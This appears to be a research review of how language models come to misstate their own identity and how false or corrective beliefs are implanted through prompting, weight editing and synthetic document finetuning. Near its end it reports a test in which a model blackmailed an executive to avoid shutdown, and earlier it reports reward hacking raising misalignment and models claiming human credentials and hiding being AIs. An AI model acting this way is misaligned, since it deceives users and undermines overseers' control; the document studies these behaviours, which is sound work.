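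Conversely, if Tessel picked up both a name and a set of habits from ChatGPT's answers, teaching it to say its name is Tessel could leave the habits unchanged. None of these experiments tested that.

### Does a wrong name prove distillation?

When a model calls itself by the wrong name, many people take it as a sign that its developer secretly trained it on a competitor's outputs, and there is a reasonable case for this. Krishna and Jain point out that a student model can learn more from its teacher than the skills the developer wanted, and that its answers about itself may then reveal which model taught it.

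Anthropic bases its own accusations on different evidence. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and unusual patterns of requests. In September, Anthropic said Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, and Moonshot for more than 23 million. If those records are accurate, they show distillation regardless of what the resulting models call themselves.

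Others reject the accusation or think people use it to explain too much. After a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3, several AI experts called the US claims "political" and "reckless" and complained of a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). They also argued that training on another model's outputs isn't theft, which is a separate question from whether Moonshot did it. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 became public only 15 days before K3's launch. That is a fair reply about Fable, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models, and K3 gave the version label of Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's test.

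The Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report. China's commerce ministry had already called the American accusations groundless. Zvi Mowshowitz says distillation from Claude is "clearly part of the story" of K3 but nowhere near all of it.

The July experiment weakens one objection to the distillation theory. A reader of Berczi and Kim's post doubted the simple version of the theory because a company could replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the data. Replacing the name might work, but removing it didn't in the experiment, so even a careful company could end up with a model that claims to be Claude.

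The researchers nevertheless call a model's answer about its name weak evidence of where its training data came from, because pretraining text influences the answer, a little fine-tuning can induce it and later training can hide it. That seems right for claims to be ChatGPT but somewhat too strong for claims to be Claude. Compared with training on human answers, training on GPT-4o's answers made OLMo-3-32B claim to be GPT about 1.5 times as often, while training on Sonnet 4's answers made it claim to be Claude about 19 times as often. A model that often calls itself Claude has therefore probably been trained on a good deal of Claude's writing. But that writing could have come from the public web, and a thousand answers were enough to produce the increase in the experiment.

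Deliberate identity training complicates this further. Berczi and Kim suspect that companies specifically train their models not to claim to be ChatGPT. They cite Greenblatt's finding that K3's reasoning mentioned avoiding the claim that OpenAI made it three times as often as the claim that Anthropic did. A model that has learned to avoid the most common wrong name may give the next most common one instead.

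Writing habits can also be evidence of distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the Llama-3.3-70B answers it checked, and the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But a distiller can suppress such habits with a customized prompt, so their absence is only weak evidence against distillation.

Distillation may have affected the July experiment. Among the instruct models, only some Chinese ones strongly took on Claude's or Gemini's name, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5. If it did, the Qwen instruct model may have learned Claude's style from Alibaba's training data as well as from the web. OLMo-3-32B provides clearer evidence because its pretraining data are public and it had no instruct training before the experiment.

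## One experiment that compares prompting, weight editing and fine-tuning

The July experiments showed how a wrong name can get into a model's weights, but they didn't test ways of getting it out. For a direct comparison of Harbor Lab's three options, we have to turn to research on facts about the world. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of giving models 24 false claims: a system prompt, direct weight editing and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The models readily used claims from a system prompt but often dropped them when challenged. Weight editing did poorly on almost every test. Claims taught by SDF usually held up, unless they contradicted basic knowledge.

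None of the claims was about the model itself, so applying these results to Tessel is an inference. Some of the researchers had helped develop SDF, but the team tried to improve all three methods and reported the best version of each.

### What counts as a deep belief

The researchers divided belief depth into three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim when it thinks for longer or when someone argues against it. The third part is whether the model's internal representations of the claim resemble those of genuine knowledge.

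One of the false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F. Getting a model to repeat the number is fairly easy. A model that treated 450°F as normal would also use that temperature in code for a smart oven, allow for extra oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and keep to the figure if a critic objected.

The researchers wrote up each claim as a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The extra detail settles questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. Harbor Lab would need a similar description of Tessel, covering its privacy policy and where to report bugs as well as its name.

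The 24 claims fell into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped the April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing, because its training text ended earlier |
| Before knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 | News reports that they rejected it |
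| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks with methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that conflicts with the claim |

The grades are rules of thumb. The cake claim counts as egregious, along with the claims that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places and that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall.

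### The three methods

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, an instruct model from Meta, and each copy received one claim at a time.

For the prompting method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, all meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that did best when the model had to choose between the true and false accounts, shown side by side. This worked better than filling the prompt with 20 sample exchanges or pasting in the universe context, so the comparison was fair to prompting.

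For weight editing, the researchers used AlphaEdit, which changes weights in a single layer so that the model's representation of a subject leads to a new answer. AlphaEdit takes only short replacements, such as changing "350F" to "450F" in a sentence about the best temperature for baking cakes, so they broke each universe context into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet convert each claim to this form.

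SDF took five steps:

1. A language model read the universe context and listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It came up with specific ideas for documents of each type, and then wrote the documents.
3. It criticized and revised each draft once. A second round of revision didn't help.
4. The researchers put a short, fixed tag in front of each document and mixed 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
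5. They fine-tuned the model to predict the next word of this text, as in the first phase of training. The model saw the tag but did not learn to produce it.

The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of 20 million tokens per claim. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, so cost would not be much of an obstacle for Harbor Lab.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim where it doesn't belong. Without them, a model that had learned a false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio might mention it to someone asking for advice on a career in health policy. With the tag, the model learns to bring up the subject mainly when the tag is present. But these measures can also make the model use the belief too little. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models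 trained by SDF stated the new belief when asked directly but often failed to use it in tasks. The researchers dropped both the tag and the web pages to make the belief more available. Harbor Lab would face the same choice between a Tessel that mentions Harbor Lab too often and one that fails to mention it when a question is indirect.

### Use in related tasks

Three tests measured generality. Downstream tasks were practical jobs for which the claim mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications concerned a consequence of the claim without mentioning it, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. Fermi estimates were rough calculations, such as the bakery's maintenance budget, in which the claim mattered only after several steps.

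Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded answers it rated ambiguous. The results therefore don't show how often a model avoided taking a position.

Prompting and SDF both did well on all three tests, though less well on egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF's results are more surprising than prompting's, because the model trained on articles and textbooks and then had to apply the claim as an assistant using tools.

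Another false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios, a discovery credited to an invented researcher, Dr. Elena Marconi. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the prompted model and the SDF model both cited Marconi's research and recommended the courses. The model edited with AlphaEdit listed arguments on each side and did not mention the discovery.

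AlphaEdit may have done badly partly because the claims were complicated. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing context blurred the representation that AlphaEdit was supposed to change, and giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. "Harbor Lab makes Tessel" is much simpler, so the experiment may understate how well editing would work on that fact, and it provides no evidence about how well an edit to "I am Tessel" would work.

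### Why the documents have to vary

In an appendix to the study, the researchers examine why SDF affected indirect answers. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. The number of prompts made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect ones.

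If self-beliefs work the same way, training the model on 40,000 rewordings of "I am Tessel, made by Harbor Lab" would teach it to answer "Who are you?" but might not change its answer about whose privacy policy applies. Harbor Lab would do better to train it on support pages, bug reports, contracts and reviews written as if the fact were already known.

Models learned more from documents that stated the claim clearly and agreed with the universe context. The documents' realism made little difference, and it didn't matter whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Models usually began to adopt a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though egregious claims needed more.

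Synthetic conversations worked about as well as documents when the model trained on both sides. Training only on the assistant's side, the usual practice, was less effective. This matters for Tessel because conversations are the obvious place to teach a model to say "I".

Models trained only on English documents were as likely to give the false answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. The surveys of deployed models found much larger differences between languages in the names models gave for themselves, perhaps because a competing name can be common in one language and rare in another, which isn't true of baking temperatures.

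### Resistance to challenge

When the researchers challenged the false claims, belief persisted more in the SDF models than in the prompted ones. In one test, they told the model in a system prompt, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones. In the Kansas example, the SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

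The instruction doesn't quite fit the prompted model, since nobody had fine-tuned it. In effect, it allowed the model to disregard its earlier instructions. But it still showed that the prompt had left the model's old knowledge intact. A Tessel that relied on its system prompt might likewise go back to calling itself ChatGPT if a user asked what it really was underneath.

In the critique test, the researchers showed the model an answer based on the false claim and asked it to find the error. SDF models usually missed the error unless the claim was egregious. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Models were sometimes better at finding the error when told that another model had written the text. Harbor Lab could try this by asking Tessel to check another assistant's account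 of who made Tessel.

In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to talk the model out of the claim. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while the SDF models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context. Adding up to ten distracting questions at a time didn't weaken the SDF beliefs either.

The researchers also tested whether longer reasoning would make a model reject a false claim. They used Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and six of the claims. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyze the question more rigorously, or to imagine that it had a full working day. They also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. None of these consistently reduced belief, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question,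 its reasoning included the common advice to use 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself, so they don't show what a stronger model would do if it reasoned for longer.

Showing the model a document that contradicted the claim did reduce belief substantially. The researchers made it appear that the model had searched the web and found the true account, and many SDF models then accepted it. But when they gave an unmodified model a search result supporting the false claim, its belief shifted about as much. Models seem to defer to an authoritative document whichever side it supports. So even a well-trained Tessel might call itself Claude inside a coding agent whose instructions say that it is Claude.

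Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, later ran similar tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They used SDF to train 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about one claim. When challenged, these copies stuck to their claims more often than a model given the claim in its prompt, even when Sutradhar and Roger had trained that model to believe its prompts. When a model without either kind of training went along with a claim in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. Kimi K2.5 similarly explained that its name came from its system instructions.

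A system prompt may still work better for a name than for a baking temperature. There is good reason to doubt a temperature that contradicts every cookbook, but the system prompt is where an operator would normally give an assistant its name. The experiment can't settle this because all its prompts were designed to convince the model of something false.

### Belief or pretense

A model might pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the false claims. To check this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when told to examine its reasoning. In another test, where a false answer would have caused real harm, the pretending model kept to the subtle and before-cutoff claims much less often than the SDF models did, which suggests that SDF had produced something other than pretense.

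They also trained models to pretend to believe a claim, by fine-tuning them on conversations with a system prompt that called the claim false and told the model to act as if it were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. By contrast, starting each training document with a warning that its contents were false had little effect on how well the model learned the more plausible claims.

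Harbor Lab might have this problem if all its training conversations began with "You are Tessel". The model could learn to follow the prompt and go back to its old name when the prompt was missing. The comparison is loose, since Harbor Lab would not describe the name as false or ask the model to pretend. Still, leaving the system prompt out of some of the conversations would be an easy precaution.

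*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that these precautions don't remove the basic difficulty. After SDF, researchers still have to work out what the model believes, using much the same tools as for any other model. The model may be role-playing, or a belief may appear in some contexts and not in others. According to the paper, whether this happens probably depends mostly on what the belief is about, and much less on how the model acquired it. This is a problem for self-beliefs because the right answer to a question about identity can change with context. Tessel has to answer to "Penny" when the bank's system prompt gives it that name, whereas the right temperature for a cake is the same whoever asks.

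### Truth probes

The third part of belief depth is measured with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. The researchers trained truth probes on 200 statements that put real entities into categories such as company, artist or plant, some correctly and some incorrectly. They then applied the probes to the implanted claims and counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false.

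Models corrected by prompting or SDF usually passed the standard probe, except on the most egregious claims. But the prompted models then dropped their claims when challenged, so the probe is a poor test of whether a correction will last. Telling the models to doubt themselves lowered the probe's readings much more after prompting than after SDF, so a probe is more informative when the model is also put under some pressure.

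The researchers also ran a stricter test, using what they call an adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because the training data included other implanted falsehoods, a false claim passed only if the probe still classified it as true.

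Most of the false claims failed. The only ones that passed were SDF claims about events, namely all of those set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. Slocum and colleagues treat this as evidence that SDF can produce beliefs resembling genuine knowledge, but only when the claims are plausible.

A model might fail the test even if it believes the claim. The probe may have picked up on the documents' style, since they used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. It partly detected whether a statement seemed normal or unusual, and partly whether it resembled a hypothetical scenario. Harbor Lab could reduce this problem by having its documents mention Tessel as something ordinary.

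### Which grade would "I was made by Harbor Lab" belong to?

Plausibility was the best predictor of whether SDF would work. For each claim, before training, the researchers gave the model a question with a true and a false answer and measured the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in belief between claims after training. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor. SDF's success apparently depends on how strongly the model already favors another answer, regardless of whether the claim sounds absurd to a person.

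The rest of this argument is inference. "Harbor Lab makes an assistant called Tessel" most resembles an event after the knowledge cutoff, because nothing in the training text contradicts it. The grade for "I was made by Harbor Lab" depends on the model's existing answers about its identity. If it gives a different name each time, as Perceptron Mk1 did, no strong belief competes with the claim, which still resembles an after-cutoff event. If it consistently answers that OpenAI made it, the claim contradicts something it has learned, but not basic knowledge, since small companies release assistants all the time. The claim is then closest to the before-cutoff grade, in which SDF generally worked well.

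Harbor Lab could check this before paying for any training by asking Tessel to choose between OpenAI and Harbor Lab as its maker and measuring the probability of each answer. An unfamiliar name will probably get a low probability whatever the model believes about itself, so the test should include another unfamiliar company for comparison.

The after-cutoff results are a somewhat optimistic guide to correcting Tessel. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and made up versions in which they didn't happen. Those versions were often more plausible than the truth, and even the unmodified model tended to agree with them, whereas Tessel would not already lean toward "Harbor Lab". The unmodified model also declined to answer half of the direct questions about such events, and the researchers left those refusals out.

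A true correction may be no easier to implant than a false claim, because training documents aren't marked as true or false, and even explicit warnings had little effect on the plausible claims. The correction should have an advantage later, when the model encounters outside evidence. If Tessel searches the web, it should find Harbor Lab's own pages and other evidence that supports the correction, whereas the cake model would find thousands of recipes that contradict its belief. The experiment implanted true claims only as a control for the probes, so it doesn't show whether they hold up better under challenge.

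### Where the comparison with Tessel may break down

All 24 claims were in the third person, so the experiment did not test whether a model that has read about Tessel would connect the name with "I".

The correction may have to break an old association as well as add a new one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested SDF on Llama 3.3 70B with a belief about reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in other ways too. Jose and Stastny hoped to prevent this wider misbehavior by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers.

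The model seemed to accept the idea, expressing the belief far more often than before on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including a debate. But when it later learned to exploit flawed coding tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. SDF did work as intended when the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can predictably add a new association but does not easily override an old one.

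Tessel's case probably involves both kinds of association. The link between Tessel and Harbor Lab is new, but the link between ChatGPT's writing style and the name "ChatGPT" is old, and the July experiments suggest that identity training can leave that older link in place. Tessel might therefore pass every test in this experiment and still start calling itself ChatGPT after more training on ChatGPT-like answers. Reward hacking is very different from a model's name, so this is only a reason to test for this outcome.

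### Damage to other knowledge

SDF can also make a model too likely to rate nonexistent things as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used it to give finished models various hidden behaviors, then asked the models whether unrelated people, companies and products were real or fictional. Before SDF, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. Afterwards, it gave 53%. The average gap between its ratings for real things and for things the researchers had made up, including a laboratory, fell from 87 points to 31. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap fell from 78 to 23.

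A tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used removed much of this effect. In one of the Qwen models, the average rating for made-up things fell from 59% to 28%. But the tag also weakened the intended behavior by about 13 points across the Qwen models.

Nutter and colleagues propose a different solution, which they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents, work out how its weights changed, and add the same change to the finished assistant. For false facts in Qwen3-14B, this avoided 73% of the damage to the model's judgments about made-up things, while the score for the facts fell only from 93 to 82. Grafting worked less well in Llama, where the intended behaviors became much weaker. It also requires access to the base model. Harbor Lab would have that if it trained Tessel from scratch, but might not if it built Tessel on another company's finished assistant.

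## Experiments with identity set by the system prompt

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't damage the model's other knowledge the way fine-tuning can, and its effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Before each answer, the software running the model joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one text, and the model predicts what comes next. If that text begins with "You are Tessel, made by Harbor Lab" and ends with "What is your name?", "Tessel" becomes a much more likely answer than "ChatGPT".

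Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, the download page for a version of Kimi K2, gives a typical identity line for a system prompt: "You are Kimi, an AI assistant created by Moonshot AI." Moonshot calls this a good default for anyone who needs no special instructions. A company that does need them will probably write its own prompt, which will lack the identity line unless the company copies it over. The page also has a code sample that sends the model the question "Who are you?" with no system prompt. The answer then depends on the weights, or on a default prompt hidden in the chat template. This model is one of the Kimi models that called themselves Claude in the surveys.

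Other text in the conversation can also override an identity line in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the Indonesian edition of the company's documentation, shows how one developer tries to prevent this. The prompt names Claude Opus 5 as the currently selected version and notes that users can switch models partway through, so earlier messages that name a different model may still be accurate. It also explains that Anthropic redirects some questions from its Fable models to Opus 5, so a user who chose Fable may correctly be told that Opus is answering. In long conversations, Anthropic attaches a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions. The company presumably found that Claude follows instructions less reliably as a conversation grows, but the page gives no measurements.

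### What changes along with the name

If the line in the system prompt is what makes a model link "I" to a name, changing the line should also change the model's other answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested this on models' beliefs about themselves. The researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. A model with no preference would match its own name with pleasant words and its rival's with unpleasant ones about half the time.

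In the companies' web apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favored themselves. GPT-4o favored itself over Gemini on 98% of the words. Through the API, where GPT-4o had no system prompt and was confused about its name, it did so on 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The researchers then added one line to the system prompt, giving either the model's true identity or that of the rival in the test. They ran each version 240 times. They used the same method to measure preferences for the companies and their chief executives.

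| Preference measured | Model given its true identity | Model given the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |

GPT-4o's preferences reversed almost completely when a line in the system prompt called it Gemini. This is a ripple effect, since the line didn't include anything about which company was better. GPT-4o also matched "GPT" with words such as "I" and "mine" 98% of the time under its true identity, but 6% of the time when it was called Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, and its opinion of Pichai, Google's chief executive, hardly moved. The effect also appeared when the researchers told a model that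 it was Kingo, an invented model. It then preferred Kingo's maker, Ramp AI, which was also invented.

The effect also appeared in practical advice. In 11,520 further queries, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a job candidate who had praised one of two models, security software built on one of them, and the safety of a medical chatbot. They favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were small, often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. For example, GPT-4o rated the security software 5.74 if it ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88, respectively.

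The researchers argue that these models were doing more than repeating a name or playing a role. The line "You are not ChatGPT" contains the same name as "You are ChatGPT", but it did not produce the same preference and often strengthened the preference for the rival, which is convincing evidence against simple repetition. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased made little difference, but this is weaker evidence against role-playing, because a model can play Gemini and try to be fair at the same time. GPT-4o's preference was also absent when no line assigned an identity, as we would expect if it had been playing a role.

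The main models in these experiments are now old, although Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models gave similar results. If newer models respond the same way, one sentence in the system prompt could change Tessel's answers about its maker as well as its name. It might also make Tessel a slightly biased judge of Harbor Lab's products. A false sentence worked nearly as well on GPT-4o as a true one, so an operator could undo the correction just as easily.

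A system prompt that gives only a name may change a model's stated identity less than one that also gives its maker. In a small informal test of ten models, a user wrote "You are Aria, who are you?" with no system prompt. Most took the name, but GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and one version of Claude Opus 4.5 still named their real makers. This is fine for a bank that only wants to rename its assistant. Tessel may have learned the wrong maker in training, so its system prompt should give both its name and its maker.

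A new name also leaves most of a model's habits in place. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method for identifying a model from its one-word answers to a fixed set of questions. The test compared 14 models with 94 candidate profiles, all built without a system prompt. With 31 questions asked four times each, the method identified the right model 100% of the time without a system prompt and 91% of the time with the prompt "You are Ava, a friendly assistant."

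This matters for Tessel because the July training experiments suggest that a ChatGPT-like style can itself lead a model to use the name "ChatGPT". As a conversation grows longer, Tessel's own answers make up more of the text it reads, and they might gradually lead it to use the old name again. This is a guess, but Harbor Lab could test it by asking Tessel its name after one message and again after a hundred.

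### Would a model rather have a different identity?

Some 2026 experiments put longer descriptions of identity in the system prompt and asked models whether they would like to change them. The descriptions identified the model with, for example, its weights, its character or a single conversation. None gave a model another company's name, so the results concern models' beliefs about their own nature and are only indirectly relevant to Tessel's problem.

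The first of these experiments included one deliberately contradictory description, which models preferred least. But it appeared beside a coherent version of the same identity, which may have made the contradictions easier to spot. A follow-up therefore used contradictory versions of several identities without showing the coherent versions alongside them. One contradictory version expressed solidarity with other copies of the model but also called them strangers. Across 4,200 trials, five models (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3) each started with one identity and rated how much they would like to switch to various others.

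Every coherent identity got a higher average rating than its contradictory counterpart. But when the system prompt assigned a contradictory identity, models tended to keep it. It had the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12. Most of this tendency came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred their assigned identity every time. Grok criticized contradictions in the alternatives while describing its own contradictory identity as consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its assigned identity and often rejected it, though it sometimes argued that they captured something true about itself.

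A rating is only a stated preference, and the follow-up reported no error bars. It also didn't test whether a model would resist a correction. But it suggests that Harbor Lab shouldn't ask Tessel to check its own identity prompt, since a model may approve of a description mainly because it is already in the prompt.

### Prompts that lead a model to hide that it is an AI

An operator can also use the system prompt to give a model a human identity. *When Models Fabricate Credentials* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open models in four human roles (neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner and classical musician). The controls were an empty system prompt and one that called the model an AI assistant. Each conversation had four questions about where the model's knowledge and reasoning came from, beginning with how it had acquired its expertise. Each model had 50 conversations under each of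 the six prompts, for a total of 19,200 answers.

For each answer, another model judged whether the tested model had acknowledged being an AI in any way, even by mentioning training data. Diep checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 95.5% of them.

| Identity in the system prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
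| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.7% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.1% |

In the neurosurgeon role, models often claimed to have attended medical school, completed a surgical residency and earned board certification. Model size did not reliably predict this behavior. A 14-billion-parameter model acknowledged being an AI in 61.4% of its answers in professional roles, compared with 4.1% for a 70-billion-parameter model. The rate could also vary widely by role, with Gemma 3 4B acknowledging it was an AI 68 percentage points less often as a neurosurgeon than as a financial advisor. Diep suggests that models may have learned to be more open about what they are from the many legal disclaimers in financial writing.

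None of the questions asked "Are you an AI?", and some of the models might have admitted to being one if asked directly. They may also have taken the prompt as a request to write fiction. In a second experiment, Diep added "You are roleplaying as" to the neurosurgeon prompt, and the rate fell from 23.7% to 13.7%. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" instead raised it only to 28.3%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 65.8%.

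Diep concludes that the professional role suppresses the models' existing habit of disclosing that they are AIs. The models may instead simply follow whatever instructions they get. Diep replies that, if so, permission to disclose should have brought the disclosure rate close to 100%, and the general honesty instruction should have worked better. This is reasonable, though an instruction can also fail because it is vague, and "your true nature" is an odd way to refer to being software. Under either explanation, the models evidently still had the information that they were AIs, since adding one sentence to the prompt removed many of the false answers that the assigned role had produced.

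That sentence doesn't work on every model. It took Mistral Small 3.2 from 0.5% to 90%, but Llama 4 Scout dropped from 13% to 5%. If a bank deploys Tessel as Penny, it should state outright in the system prompt that Penny is an AI, and test the exact role it plans to use. Harbor Lab can't enforce this once it has published the weights, and others can also use the system prompt to give Tessel a false name.

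### Training a model to believe its prompt

When Slocum and colleagues put claims about the world in a model's prompt, the model abandoned those claims when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger tried to fix this by training a model to treat whatever its prompt stated as something it already knew. They wanted a faster way to study how models with false beliefs behave, because ordinary SDF needs a new round of training for every set of claims.

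Prompt-conditioned SDF puts a claim inside a special tag in the system prompt, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. The model learns to predict the document but not the claim. The main version of Qwen3-8B was trained on almost 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims, most of them false. One example paired the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared with a short essay mourning it. The training data also included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

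Sutradhar and Roger then put new false claims in the tag. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the claim when neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentions the tag or the prompt. An answer that begins "The provided facts state that…" counts as a failure.

On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase from 100 facts upward. An appendix implies a rate of about 0.54 at 100 facts, so the exact rate there is uncertain. The test claims came from the same generator as the training facts. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, at about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

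Each fact had 100 documents, so adding facts also added documents. But the variety of facts seems to matter more than the number of documents. In a separate test, 20,000 documents about only 40 facts produced a rate of 0.32, well below the rate for 10,000 documents about 100 facts in the main test. The model apparently has to see many different claims before it learns to believe the tag in general.

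The trained model did nearly as well as ordinary SDF on questions about a claim's consequences and on rough calculations, but it cited the prompt much more often in practical tasks. It also lagged behind SDF on events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger think it attributes these facts to the prompt because it could not have learned them anywhere else. "Harbor Lab makes Tessel" is the same kind of fact, so the method is likely to work less well for Tessel.

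To test whether the model would keep to the false claim when challenged, a user asked if it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model kept to the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%, a large improvement but still short of ordinary SDF. The new method did less harm than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the original model scored 0.94, the prompt-conditioned model 0.84 and the ordinary SDF models 0.62.

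All of these claims were about the world, but Sutradhar and Roger also tried some statements about the model's own situation. For these they used a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which had gone through the same training and a further stage described below. In a test scenario, the model worked as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. Stating in the tag that the mailbox was real, and that the scenario was therefore not a test, had no clear effect. The model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with the statement and 13 of 120 without it. But the model rarely suspected a test even without the statement, so there was little suspicion to reduce. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed the statement.

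### Looking for doubt inside the model

A model might learn to act in line with the tag while still representing the claim internally as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked for this with the Jacobian lens, a technique that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers. Only the last list converts directly into probabilities for the next word. The lens estimates which words an earlier list makes more likely. If *h* is the list at layer *l*, the lens multiplies it by a matrix *J_l* that approximates how changes to that list affect the last one. The model's usual last step then turns *J_l h* into a ranking of words. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged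 the count over the middle layers.

The average count was 0.534 just after the original model read a false claim in the tag and 0.007 just after it read a true one. For the prompt-conditioned model, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer separated false claims from true ones. For an ordinary SDF model, the count was 0.006 for the claim it had learned and 0.324 for false claims that only other models had learned.

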